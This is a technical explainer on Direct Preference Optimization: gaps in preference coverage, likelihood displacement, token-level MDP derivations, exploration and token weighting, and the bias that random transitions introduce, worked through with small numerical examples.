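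DPO's loss can also leave the probabilities of responses that are missing from the preference data undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, the reference policy is uniform and β is 1. Raters compare only A and B, and 80% prefer A. The loss is lowest when A is four times as probable as B, but C can have any probability below 1.

| Policy (A, B, C) | Average loss | KL divergence from the reference |
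|---|---|---|
| (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) | 0.500 | 0.16 |
| (0.04, 0.01, 0.95) | 0.500 | 0.88 |

The last two policies both have the lowest possible loss. The first of them is optimal if C's reward is 0.22 higher than A's, and the second if it is 3.17 higher. The votes contain no information about C, so we can't use them to tell which policy is optimal.

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that in general the loss stays the same if we multiply the probabilities of all the compared responses to a prompt by the same factor and spread the remaining probability over the other responses in any way. This is impossible when the comparisons cover every response, because the probabilities must add up to 1. For the loss to determine the policy, the comparisons must also connect the responses.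 If raters compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the two pairs, the loss doesn't determine how probable one pair is relative to the other.

Raising β doesn't stop probability from moving to C. The β in DPO's loss sets the gap between compared responses but doesn't penalize that shift. At β = 5, the policy (0.028, 0.022, 0.95) has the lowest possible loss.

In the two-stage method, C's reward is also unknown, and the reward model's estimate of it may be bad. But stage two samples from the policy, so it applies the KL penalty to C whenever the policy produces it. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) explains part of DPO's disadvantage this way. It proves that methods using a fixed dataset need coverage of everything the policies in the class might produce, while reinforcement learning with fresh samples needs only partial coverage.

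DPO can fail despite good coverage if the policy class is wrong. In the example from Gopalan and colleagues, DPO can make the policy worse even though the reference policy gives every response a probability of one third.

### Why preferred responses lose probability

In the last row of the table above, A's probability has fallen from 0.333 to 0.04, although A won 80% of its votes. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) uses the term *likelihood displacement* for cases where a preferred response's probability falls along with the loss. The displacement is benign if the probability moves to equally good responses, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones, such as those with the opposite meaning. Catastrophic displacement can happen even when training uses a single prompt and one-token responses.

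Missing coverage explains why the loss allows displacement, but not why training moves toward it. To find out why, Kim and colleagues took gradient steps on a language model. After one step on a single pair, the winner's probability rose and the loser's fell, as expected. The probability of a response similar in meaning to the winner also rose. After one step on a whole dataset, however, many winners became less probable. They attribute this to similarity between responses, since an update meant for one response also changes the probabilities of others like it.

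The winner and loser in a pair often resemble each other too. Two summaries of the same post may share many phrases, so a change that makes the loser's phrases less likely can also lower the winner's probability. *DPO-Shift* (2025) identifies this similarity as an important cause of the drop, and reports that both responses lose probability on test data as well as on the training pairs.

A fall in a preferred response's probability is not always a mistake, because the optimal policy also lowers the probability of a response that is better than the one it was paired with but worse than other available responses. To tell whether a fall is harmful, we have to look at the responses that gained probability.

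### Fresh samples and stronger penalties

The most direct way to fill a gap in coverage is to generate new responses from the current policy and collect votes on them. If training has reached probabilities of (0.04, 0.01, 0.95) for A, B and C, nearly every new pair will include C. If C is bad, it will lose when raters compare it with A or B, and the next round of training will lower its probability.

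Kim and colleagues tried a version of this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They sampled several responses to each prompt, and a separate reward model chose the best one as the new winner. After one round, the model beat ordinary DPO in 52.7% of comparisons. After a second round, which used samples from the improved model, it won 58.6%. The first win rate is barely above chance, and the method needs a reward model, which DPO was meant to avoid.

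New preference pairs don't always make up for a restricted policy class. In the first example from Shi and colleagues, DPO still returns the reference policy with new pairs at every step, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring its updates close to those of the original objective. But when Shi and colleagues changed the rewards to 24, 12 and 0, new pairs raised the probability of the best response from about 0.59 with the original data to 0.87, the highest the class allows.

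Another remedy is to add a penalty that covers uncompared responses. *The Importance of Online Data* proposes *hybrid preference optimization* (HyPO), which keeps the DPO loss for the votes and adds a KL penalty calculated on fresh samples. Generating these samples takes computing time, but raters don't have to compare them. In the three-response example, a very small penalty of this kind selects about (0.50, 0.12, 0.38), the policy closest to the reference of those with the lowest DPO loss. This is a cautious default, but it doesn't determine C's reward, and a large penalty would also shrink the gap between A and B.

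A third option, DPO-Positive (DPOP), penalises the policy when a winner's probability falls below its reference value. In the MMLU-Pro test by Gopalan and colleagues, DPOP scored 32.6%, against 27.1% for DPO. When they trained on part of MMLU-Pro itself, the difference was smaller, 48.3% against 46.6%. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, however, DPO improved more than DPOP at ranking held-out pairs from RewardBench 2, a test for reward models. DPOP's penalty covers only the winners in the dataset and doesn't control where the rest of the probability goes.

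### What to monitor

The training loss can't reveal any of these problems by itself. A developer can look for them with a few other measurements:

- **Log-probabilities of winners and losers, recorded separately.** If held-out winners are falling, generate responses to the same prompts and read what has replaced them.
- **KL divergence on the policy's own samples.** In the three-response example, this separates the two policies with equal loss. Log-ratios on the recorded pairs can't do so reliably, because the drift may be towards responses outside the dataset.
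- **The quality of new responses compared with the reference policy's.** Raters or an independent reward model can judge them. A policy that ranks the recorded pairs better may still produce worse answers than the model it started from.
- **The accuracy of a reward model trained on the same votes.** If it predicts held-out votes much better than DPO's implicit reward, the policy class may be too restricted or the votes too few for DPO, and the two-stage method is worth trying.
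- **Sensitivity to the mix of comparisons.** Retrain after giving some kinds of pair more weight. If the policy changes much more than it does between random seeds, the network may be unable to fit all the votes at once, or there may be too few votes on some pairs.

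## Extending the loss to sequences with predictable transitions

The derivation of DPO treats a whole response as one choice, so it doesn't cover a model that takes several actions with other events between them, and it gives no meaning to the log-ratio of a single token. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues address both problems by deriving the same loss for a Markov decision process (MDP) with deterministic transitions. In this setting, the policy must weigh each action's immediate reward against what the action makes possible later.

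### Soft values

Suppose someone writes "My laptop has frozen", and a model can give only four two-word replies: "Great question", "Great point", "Try restarting" and "Try harder". "Great" gets a reward of 1 for friendliness, and either word after it gets 0. "Try" gets 0, "restarting" gets 3 and "harder" gets 0. The reference policy gives each available word a probability of one half, and β is 1.

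The *soft value* of a state, V(s), is the highest expected future reward, minus future KL penalties, that any policy can achieve from s. The soft value of an action, Q(s, a), is the action's immediate reward plus the expected soft value of the next state. At each state, the policy therefore faces a small bandit problem with Q in place of the reward:

V(s) = max over π of Σ_a π(a | s) · [ Q(s, a) − β · log( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) ]

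We already know the solution. It is the reward-policy formula with Q in place of r, and V(s) in place of β · log Z(x):

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β ),  where V(s) = β · log Σ_a π_ref(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β)

Taking logarithms gives

β · log( π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

The right-hand side is the *advantage*, measured here against the soft value of the state. In a bandit nothing follows the action, so Q is just the reward, and the policy reveals the reward up to a constant. In an MDP the policy reveals the advantage, which also depends on everything that could come next. (Rafailov and colleagues include β · log π_ref in Q, so their equations look different. The version here keeps it separate, as do Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*.)

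We find the values in the example by working backwards. The reply ends after the second word, so the value there is 0. After "Try", the value is log(½e³ + ½) = 2.355.

| State | Next word | Reward | Value of next state | Q | Log-ratio (Q − V) | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (V = 1.892) | Great | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.892 | 0.205 |
| Start (V = 1.892) | Try | 0 | 2.355 | 2.355 | 0.464 | 0.795 |
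| After "Great" (V = 0) | question | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| After "Great" (V = 0) | point | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| After "Try" (V = 2.355) | restarting | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.645 | 0.953 |
| After "Try" (V = 2.355) | harder | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.355 | 0.047 |

"Great" has a higher immediate reward than "Try" but a lower log-ratio, so reading the log-ratios as immediate rewards would rank the two opening words in the wrong order.

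### How the intermediate values cancel

When transitions are deterministic, the relation between Q and V, called the *Bellman equation*, needs no average over next states:

Q(s_h, a_h) = r(s_h, a_h) + V(s_{h+1})

Replacing Q with V plus the log-ratio term gives the immediate reward:

r(s_h, a_h) = β · log( π*(a_h | s_h) / π_ref(a_h | s_h) ) + V(s_h) − V(s_{h+1})

Now add this up over a trajectory of H steps. The first step contributes V(s₁) − V(s₂), the next contributes V(s₂) − V(s₃), and so on. Every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only V(s₁) and the value at the end remain. The value at the end is zero because no reward can follow:

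Σ_h r(s_h, a_h) = V(s₁) + β · Σ_h log( π*(a_h | s_h) / π_ref(a_h | s_h) )

For "Try restarting", the sum is 1.892 + 0.464 + 0.645, which equals the total reward of 3 apart from rounding. For "Great question", it is 1.892 − 0.892 + 0 = 1. When a rater compares the two, V(s₁) cancels, as β · log Z(x) did before. The summed log-ratios differ by 2, so the rater prefers "Try restarting" with probability σ(2) = 0.881.

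This gives the DPO loss again, with each response's log-ratio written as a sum over its steps. The derivation depends on these conditions:

- Both trajectories start in the same state. Otherwise the two starting values differ, and their difference stays in the comparison.
- Both trajectories end where no further reward is possible. If we cut one short, the value of the state at the cut stays in the sum.
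- Votes follow the Bradley-Terry model applied to total reward. A rater who judges something else, such as the quality of individual decisions, may vote differently.
- Transitions are deterministic. If they are random, Q contains an average over possible next states while the trajectory contains only one of them, and the difference between the two does not cancel.

For text that a model writes without interruption, the new loss is identical to the old one, because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that the token-level MDP is really a bandit, since each state is just the list of actions taken so far and the transitions are deterministic. This is right for DPO's loss, because when nothing random happens between actions, choosing a sequence of them amounts to one choice from a long list. But the MDP derivation also explains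 what a single token's log-ratio means, and it covers sequences in which something other than the policy, such as a deterministic program, adds to the state predictably.

### Different rewards that produce the same votes

The MDP derivation says that each log-ratio equals an advantage. Can we work back from there to the reward for each token? Votes on complete responses don't contain enough information for this. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state and is zero at the end, and define a new reward

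r′(s_h, a_h) = r(s_h, a_h) + Φ(s_{h+1}) − Φ(s_h).

This change is called *reward shaping*. When we add up the new rewards, the intermediate terms cancel as the soft values did, and the total changes by −Φ(s₁). This change is the same for both responses to a prompt, so every vote probability stays the same. V(s) and Q(s, a) both fall by Φ(s), so the advantage and the optimal policy also stay the same.

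Here are three different rewards for the laptop example:

| Word | Original reward | Reward only at the end | Advantage as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 1 | 0 | −0.892 |
| Try | 0 | 0 | 0.464 |
| question, point | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| restarting | 3 | 3 | 0.645 |
| harder | 0 | 0 | −2.355 |

We can't determine which column is right from votes on complete replies, however many we collect. This doesn't matter for training the policy, but it does if we want to use the rewards somewhere else. Suppose we later move the model to a small display with room for only one word. "Great" is better than "Try" by 1 under the original reward, and the two words are equal under the reward at the end. "Try" is better by about 1.36 under the advantage, because the advantage still counts a second word that can no longer follow.

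Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward consistent with the votes under the Bradley-Terry model is equivalent, up to shaping, to the log-ratio of some policy. In principle, DPO can therefore learn the optimal policy for any per-token reward, provided the comparisons share a starting state and run to the end. The theorem does not imply that the log-ratios recover the rewards a rater had in mind for each token.

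They also prove that each per-token reward corresponds to exactly one optimal Q, and conclude that a language model's logits, the raw scores that it turns into token probabilities, are always the optimal Q for some reward. This is weaker than it sounds, because even a model that writes nonsense is optimal for a reward that is high for nonsense. The connection between the reward and people's preferences comes from training on votes.

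*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows that an unlimited number of votes on complete trajectories determines the reward for every reachable step, apart from shaping, if raters follow the Bradley-Terry model. If raters also compare fragments of any length, including single steps, the votes determine the reward for every possible step exactly. Someone who needs true per-token rewards therefore needs more than votes on complete trajectories. The result also relies on noise in the votes. If raters always chose the trajectory with the higher total reward, we would learn only the order of the totals, not the distances between them.

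### What the log-ratios look like after training

Even if the votes can't identify per-token rewards, the advantages could still be useful for *credit assignment*, which means working out which parts of a response made it good or bad. Rafailov and colleagues looked for this in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model they had trained with DPO on Reddit summaries. In one post, a job applicant had been offered $38,000. The researchers took a correct summary of the post and made a second version with two errors, a salary of "250 k" and a "management position". When they coloured each token by its log-ratio, the wrong tokens stood out, and the rest had similar scores in both versions.

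This result is encouraging because the model had only seen votes on complete summaries. But it comes from one case, with two similar ones in an appendix, and the researchers call the evidence qualitative. It doesn't show how often the log-ratios find an error that nobody planted. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which ordinary DPO did less well. On a question about rearranging numbers, it was less precise than a variant called DPO-BMC, which gave higher scores to important words such as "descending order" and lower scores to mistakes. On held-out pairs, however, the variant ranked the responses correctly only slightly more often, 73.6% against 72.2%.

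A larger concern is that a high log-ratio may mean that a token resembles those in winning responses, not that it makes this response better. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares DPO's implicit reward with an ordinary reward model, which adds a small output layer to a language model. The two can share the same data, loss and starting network, but the implicit reward relied more on superficial features of the tokens and often generalised worse, especially when the wording differed from the training data.

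Rafailov and colleagues also used the derivation to predict how *beam search* should behave. Beam search keeps several partial responses at each step and extends the most probable ones. For an unfinished response of K tokens, the Bellman equation gives

Σ_h [ r(s_h, a_h) + β · log π_ref(a_h | s_h) ] + V(s_{K+1}) = V(s₁) + β · Σ_h log π*(a_h | s_h).

The left-hand side adds up the reward so far, how probable the text is under the reference policy, and the value of what could follow. V(s₁) is the same for every candidate, so searching for the most probable text under the optimal policy also finds the text with the highest total on the left. In theory, a system that searches with separate reward and value models could use the optimal policy's probabilities instead.

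They tested this on 256 held-out posts, using GPT-4 to compare the summaries with ones that people had preferred. Searching with five beams raised win rates by 10 to 15% over a single beam. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and win rates fell. Rafailov and colleagues see this as over-optimisation, in which the search finds responses whose estimated reward is too high. The results fit the theory, but the improvement alone is not strong evidence that the model has learned a good value function, because beam search can also improve language models that have had no preference training.

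Their analysis also helps explain why preferred responses lose probability during DPO. The average log-ratio of responses sampled from the reference policy is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative whenever the two policies differ. In the laptop example, the average for the first word is (−0.892 + 0.464)/2 = −0.214. Developers often make the reference policy by training a model to imitate the preferred responses. Those responses are then roughly typical of the reference policy, so their average log-ratio should fall below zero. When Rafailov and colleagues skipped the imitation stage, the preferred responses kept an average log-ratio above zero.

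### Exploring beyond the reference policy

New responses from the current policy can fill gaps in the data, but only if the policy is likely to produce them, because it can't learn from votes on responses it never tries. Xie and colleagues construct a bandit with two actions and a reference policy that almost never takes the better one. If β is below about 0.087, online DPO, which collects a new vote in each round, can remain at least 1/8 short of the best objective value for ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds, which is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01.

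Their remedy, *exploratory preference optimization* (XPO), adds one term to the loss. In each round, the current policy and the reference policy each write a response to the same prompt, and a rater picks one. XPO then minimises the DPO loss on all the votes so far plus

α · Σ log π(y),

where the sum runs over the responses that the reference policy wrote, and α is a small positive number. Minimising this term moves probability away from what the reference policy already does, so the policy has to try something else.

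The cancellation along a trajectory explains why this does more than encourage variety. Rearranging it shows that V(s₁) equals a response's total reward minus β times its summed log-ratios. If the votes keep the estimated reward fixed, lowering the response's log-probability raises the policy's implied value for the starting state. The policy then acts as if there were better responses than those sampled so far. Further sampling either produces such responses or leads to new votes that correct the estimate.

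Xie and colleagues prove that XPO gets within ε of the best objective value after a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε², without the exponential dependence on 1/β. The proof covers any MDP with deterministic transitions and a random starting state, even if the transitions are unknown. It requires a policy class that contains the optimum, bounded log-ratios, and preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model. The number of rounds also depends on how hard it is for one fixed sampling method to cover everything the policies in the class might do.

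These guarantees are not practical estimates. The bound on the remaining error includes a factor of exp(2R), where R is the largest possible total reward. For R = 5, this factor is about 22,000. According to Xie and colleagues, exponential dependence on the reward range comes with the Bradley-Terry model and appears in all earlier guarantees of this kind. The theorem also assumes that training finds the minimum of the loss, which the added term makes harder, particularly when β is small. In a preliminary experiment, XPO performed as well as other online versions of DPO while using significantly less preference data.

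### Image diffusion

A diffusion model makes an image by starting with random noise and removing it over tens to thousands of steps. In the MDP that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the state contains the prompt, the current noisy image and the step number, and the action is the next image. Most diffusion models draw fresh random numbers at each step, but this is part of how the policy samples its action. Once the policy has sampled the next image, the next state is fixed. The transitions are therefore deterministic, as with text, and the values cancel.

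The starting noise needs more care. *A Dense Reward View on Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion with Preference* (Yang, Chen and Zhou, 2024) makes it part of the starting state. Two images for the same prompt then usually start in different states, so their starting values don't cancel. Rafailov and colleagues put only the prompt in the starting state, so the noise has to come in through an action. Both images then share a starting state, but the optimal policy would make noise that leads to good images more likely. A standard diffusion model always draws the noise from the same distribution, so the policy class doesn't contain the optimum. In both versions, the loss leaves out the difference in value between the two starting noises. This is harmless if both images start from the same noise, or if the starting noise has little effect on quality.

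The probability that a diffusion model gives to a finished image is also hard to calculate, so the loss for images is an approximation even when transitions are deterministic. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that the usual method, Diffusion-DPO, uses denoising error in place of this probability. It adds noise to the winning and losing images, then measures how much better the policy removes the noise than the reference model does. Training increases this improvement on the winner relative to the loser. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a variant, D3PO, that takes its noisy images from the model's own denoising process.

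Some methods go further and apply the vote on the finished images to every step. *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking* (2025) finds, using two automatic measures of image quality, that the better of two finished images doesn't always come from the better of the two noisy images at an earlier step. This counts against copying the final vote to each step, but not against the trajectory formula, which concerns only the total.

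### Giving some tokens more weight

DPO multiplies every token's log-ratio by the same β, but tokens can still contribute different amounts to the sum because their log-ratios differ. In the laptop example, "harder" contributes −2.355 and "point" contributes 0. Many researchers have tried to weight tokens differently, on the grounds that a wrong number in an answer matters more than a comma. That reason justifies changing the weights only if training doesn't produce the right log-ratios by itself.

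*Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) was an early variant. It rewrites the Bradley-Terry model in terms of advantages and adds a further KL term to the loss. Later variants adjust the weight of each token:

- Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, set each token's weight from an existing per-token reward, which can come from a model already trained with DPO.
- Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, recalculate the weights throughout training from the size of each token's log-ratio and the reference policy's uncertainty at that point.
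- Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*, give more weight to words that a model should have based on an image but seems to have guessed.
- *TLRS-DPO* (2026) keeps the loss for the whole response and adds a correction based on a risk score for each token.

Does the formula still hold with unequal weights? Zhao and colleagues say that their normalising terms generally don't cancel between the two responses, and they call their loss an approximation. But the difficulty comes partly from how they derive it. They solve for each token as if only its immediate reward mattered, and this leaves a normalising term at every step. With soft values, the cancellation survives if β varies with the state:

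β(s_h) · log( π*(a_h | s_h) / π_ref(a_h | s_h) ) = r(s_h, a_h) + V(s_{h+1}) − V(s_h)

Adding this up cancels the intermediate values as before, so β can vary with the position or the preceding text and the formula remains exact. The formula fails if β also depends on which token the policy chooses, because an extra term then remains for each token. The weights in Zhu et al., Zhao et al. and Zhang et al. all depend on the chosen token, so their losses don't follow exactly from the original objective.

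Solving for each token separately can also give the wrong policy. In the laptop example, it would give "Great" a probability of 0.731 instead of 0.205, because it ignores what can follow "Try". Zhu and colleagues also solve for each token separately. This gives the right policy if the per-token reward is already the advantage, since the future value is then zero everywhere, but it gives the wrong policy for most other rewards.

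A method can be useful even if its derivation is inexact. Zhao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on responses ranked by a reward model. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answers to a fixed competitor's, and MT-Bench scores short conversations out of 10.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | MT-Bench score |
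|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.8% | 36.2% | 8.2 |
| Fixed token weights | 41.2% | 38.3% | 8.1 |
| TGDPO | 42.5% | 40.5% | 7.9 |
| Se-DPO | 50.6% | 43.3% | 6.9 |

Se-DPO had the best win rates and the worst conversation score, so it is hard to call the method better overall. In a separate Se-DPO training run, Zhao and colleagues found that of the 20% of tokens with the largest weights early in training, only about a third were still in the top 20% at the end. A developer who uses token scores from a partly trained model may therefore be relying on numbers that will soon change.

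*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes the data instead of the weights. It points out that a vote on complete responses gives no direct information about how they begin, although a model that begins badly may not recover. Its method, POET, cuts the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one and keeps the original vote.

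Cutting a response short breaks the condition that trajectories run to the end. Its summed log-ratios should then equal the reward so far plus the value of the state at the cut, minus V(s₁). The correct vote would therefore compare how well each text is likely to turn out, and POET assumes that the original vote is a good substitute. To check this, Xiao and colleagues had a model complete the cut responses and scored the results with a reward model. The ranking stayed the same for 91% to 98% of pairs, depending on the dataset.

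POET helped most with models that had received little earlier training. It raised DPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.9% to 24.7% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that already followed instructions well, the length-corrected rate rose from 65.9% to 70.4%, but the uncorrected rate fell from 63.3% to 58.2%. That model's win rate on Arena-Hard fell from 36.3% to 29.1%, and its answers also became about a fifth shorter.

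## Testing whether random transitions bias the loss

The multi-step version of DPO's loss relies on the intermediate values cancelling when we add up the rewards. They cancel only if each action determines the next state, which isn't the case when the model interacts with a live website, a customer or a tool with random output. The sum then has one extra term, and we can use its size to judge how far to trust the loss.

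### The luck term

With random transitions, the soft value of an action contains an average over the states that might follow:

Q(s_h, a_h) = r(s_h, a_h) + E[ V(s_{h+1}) | s_h, a_h ]

Each state is still a small bandit problem, so β times the optimal policy's log-ratio still equals Q − V. Solving for the reward gives

r(s_h, a_h) = β · log( π*(a_h | s_h) / π_ref(a_h | s_h) ) + V(s_h) − E[ V(s_{h+1}) | s_h, a_h ].

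The next step of the trajectory contributes the value of the state that actually came up, and this step subtracts only the average. The difference between the two is the *luck term*:

L_h = V(s_{h+1}) − E[ V(s_{h+1}) | s_h, a_h ]

Adding up all the steps then gives

Σ_h r(s_h, a_h) = β · Σ_h log( π*(a_h | s_h) / π_ref(a_h | s_h) ) + V(s₁) + Σ_h L_h.

Xiong and colleagues derive this identity for problems where the whole reward arrives at the end. Two of their intermediate equations omit β, but the final one includes it. If transitions are deterministic, every luck term is zero and the identity reduces to the earlier result.

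*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) splits rewards the same way in ordinary reinforcement learning, which has no reference policy. It treats the environment's randomness as the moves of a second player, "nature". A trajectory's total reward is then the average for its starting state, plus the advantages of the agent's actions (skill), plus the advantages of nature's moves (luck). In the paper's example, two people pick lottery numbers, and one wins a million because of the draw, even though both choices were equally good.

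In DPO, the implicit reward stands for skill. A rater who sees how things turned out votes on skill and luck together.

Each luck term averages zero, whatever the policy, because we have subtracted its average. Luck therefore doesn't change a policy's expected reward. But a vote compares two particular trajectories, each with its own luck. If D is the difference in skill and L and L′ are the two luck totals, the first trajectory wins with probability

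σ( D + L − L′ ),

while DPO's loss assumes σ(D). Collecting more votes doesn't help. The logistic curve isn't a straight line, so the average of σ(D + L − L′) generally differs from σ(D) even when L and L′ average zero.

Xiong and colleagues also bound the luck. If v_h is the variance of the luck term at step h, then with probability at least 0.9

|Σ_h L_h| ≤ 4 · √( Σ_h v_h ).

The paper doesn't include a proof, but the bound follows from Chebyshev's inequality if we average each variance over trajectories. By that inequality, a quantity is more than four standard deviations from its mean at most one time in 16. The variances add up because luck at one step doesn't predict luck at the next. The standard deviation of the total luck over ten equally random steps is therefore only about three times that of one step.

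### A safe action and a gamble

Suppose a policy makes a single decision. The safe action pays 1. The gamble pays 8 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing, so it pays 1.6 on average. The reference policy picks each with probability one half, and β is 1. (To fit the equations, treat the payoff as a second step with only one possible action, which is to collect it.)

The optimal policy depends on the average payoffs, so it gambles with probability e^1.6 / (e^1.6 + e^1) = 0.646. The starting value is log(½e^1.6 + ½e^1) = 1.344. The identity holds for all three possible trajectories:

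| Trajectory | Log-ratio | Starting value | Luck | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | −0.344 | 1.344 | 0 | 1 |
| Gamble, pays 8 | 0.256 | 1.344 | 6.4 | 8 |
| Gamble, pays nothing | 0.256 | 1.344 | −1.6 | 0 |

The gamble's luck averages 0.2 × 6.4 − 0.8 × 1.6 = 0. Its standard deviation is 3.2, so the bound is 12.8, twice the largest possible luck of 6.4.

Now raters compare a gamble with a safe action. They see both payoffs and vote according to the Bradley-Terry model. A gamble that paid 8 is ahead by 7 and gets 99.9% of the votes. A gamble that paid nothing is behind by 1 and gets 26.9%. Overall, the gamble wins

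0.2 × 0.999 + 0.8 × 0.269 = 0.415

of the votes. The policy's log-ratio for the gamble is the same whether or not it paid, so DPO can fit only this overall figure. Its loss is lowest when the policy gambles with probability 0.415. Comparisons between two gambles don't affect this, because the log-ratios are identical.

| Policy | Probability of gambling | Expected reward | KL divergence | Objective |
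|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 1.300 | 0 | 1.300 |
| DPO | 0.415 | 1.249 | 0.015 | 1.234 |
| Optimal | 0.646 | 1.387 | 0.043 | 1.344 |

DPO leaves the policy worse than it started, even with unlimited votes, perfect optimisation, full coverage and a policy class that contains the optimum. A smaller β makes the error worse. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gambles 99.8% of the time, while the DPO policy gambles 3.1% of the time.

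An option that leads by 7 gets hardly more votes than one that leads by 4, so the votes give too little weight to the rare large payoff.

A reward model can avoid the mistake if its input includes the outcome. It learns from the votes that a payoff of 8 is worth 7 more than the safe action and a payoff of 0 is worth 1 less. Reinforcement learning then samples gambles from the real environment, where the gamble's average advantage is 0.2 × 7 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.6. But a reward model whose input includes only the choice has to fit the same 41.5% as DPO, so it also ranks the gamble below the safe action. The reward model's input must therefore include the user's replies for a conversation and the tool results for an agent.

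Even then, the reward model has to estimate a lead of 7 from votes that go the other way about once in 1,100 times. A rough estimate is enough in this example, since any lead above 4 puts the gamble first. Larger stakes can make the rewards harder to estimate. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tested ten small delivery tasks in which entering a risky cell led to a good or a bad result with equal probability. The votes followed summed rewards, with Bradley-Terry noise. The fitted rewards gave near-optimal behaviour on all ten tasks in three of four reward settings, but on none when the good result was worth 1,000. This is probably because nearly every vote then goes to the larger total, so the votes contain little information about how much larger it is.

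### The size and direction of the bias

Random outcomes can also make DPO favour a bad risk. Suppose an agent can back up a database before changing it, for a reward of 1, or skip the backup. Skipping gives a reward of 2 nine times out of ten and −10 otherwise, an average of 0.8. Skipping wins 65.8% of votes on outcomes, so with a uniform reference and β = 1, DPO gives it a probability of 0.658, while the optimum is 0.450. The loss gives too little weight to rare successes and rare disasters for the same reason, and rare disasters are probably the bigger worry for anyone training an agent.

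The bias is small when rewards differ little, because the logistic curve is nearly straight around zero. If the payoffs in the gamble example were ten times smaller, the gamble would win 51.4% of the votes, and DPO would infer that it is better by 0.055, close to the true 0.060. But with votes so evenly split, a developer would need a great many of them to see any difference.

DPO also ranks two actions correctly when the random parts of their total payoffs are independent and have the same distribution. Say one action is better by 1 on average, and each action's payoff independently moves up or down by 3 with equal probability. The better action wins 61.7% of the votes, and DPO infers a difference of 0.48 instead of 1. In all such cases, the policy moves in the right direction but not far enough, as if β were too large. DPO is most likely to reverse the order when one action is much riskier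 than the other or has rare extreme results.

A related problem affects methods that train a policy to imitate recorded actions given the total reward that followed, then ask it for a high reward. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) explains that such policies give actions credit for lucky outcomes. In the example above, a policy asked for a reward of 8 would always gamble, even if the gamble paid off only one time in a hundred. DPO errs in the opposite direction, but both errors come from crediting the action with what the environment did.

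### Auditing a process for randomness

The first step is to list everything that enters the state between one action and the next. The policy's own sampling doesn't count, because its log-ratios already cover it.

| What comes between actions | Predictable | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Code interpreter | Fixed files, package versions and random seed | Unseeded random numbers, clocks, network calls, thread timing |
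| Web pages | Archived pages or recorded responses | Live pages and searches |
| Language model used as a tool or simulated user | Replies recorded for each possible input | Sampled replies, and often replies at temperature 0 |
| Human user | A fixed menu with one foreseeable answer | Almost everything else |
| Hidden state | The policy has seen everything that affects the result | Goals or records differ between cases that look the same |

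Even software tests can give random results. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained software engineering agents with a method that assumes deterministic transitions. They first ran each training task three times and dropped any with inconsistent results, which left 3,472 tasks. The causes of inconsistency included flaky tests, network state and the order in which threads ran. Using a frozen copy of the package repository and recorded web responses removes some of this randomness.

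Websites also change for reasons other than new content, and *Grounded Scaling* (2026) lists A/B tests, personalisation, rate limits, bot defences, session state and varying API responses. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) classes live-website tasks such as WebVoyager as nondeterministic, as well as environments whose transitions are too complicated to model, such as the open web in the BrowseComp test. For DPO, including environments because they are too complicated to model is too broad. Nobody can write down the transition rule of a huge web archive, but if the archive always returns the same page for the same request, the luck term is zero.

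Setting a language model's temperature to 0, so that it always picks the most probable token, doesn't guarantee the same reply each time. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to server load. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. A server handles requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions, so the same question can get a different answer because other people are using the server. The article also describes how to write the calculations so that batch size doesn't affect the result.

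Repeating a fixed sequence of actions many times from the same saved state, then comparing what follows, can reveal random transitions. *DSLE* (2026) gives an example from the video game *Dark Souls*. In ten runs from one saved state, a program repeated the same cycle of attacks, steps and rolls for up to 200 steps. The health of the player and the enemy first differed between runs at step 12, so a ten-step test would have missed the difference. The fights ended after anywhere from 134 to 200 steps.

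The number of runs matters as much as their length. If a step has an unusual result 10% of the time, three runs will all agree 73% of the time, so a check like the one by Li and colleagues would usually miss it. To have a 95% chance of seeing a difference, we need 29 runs.

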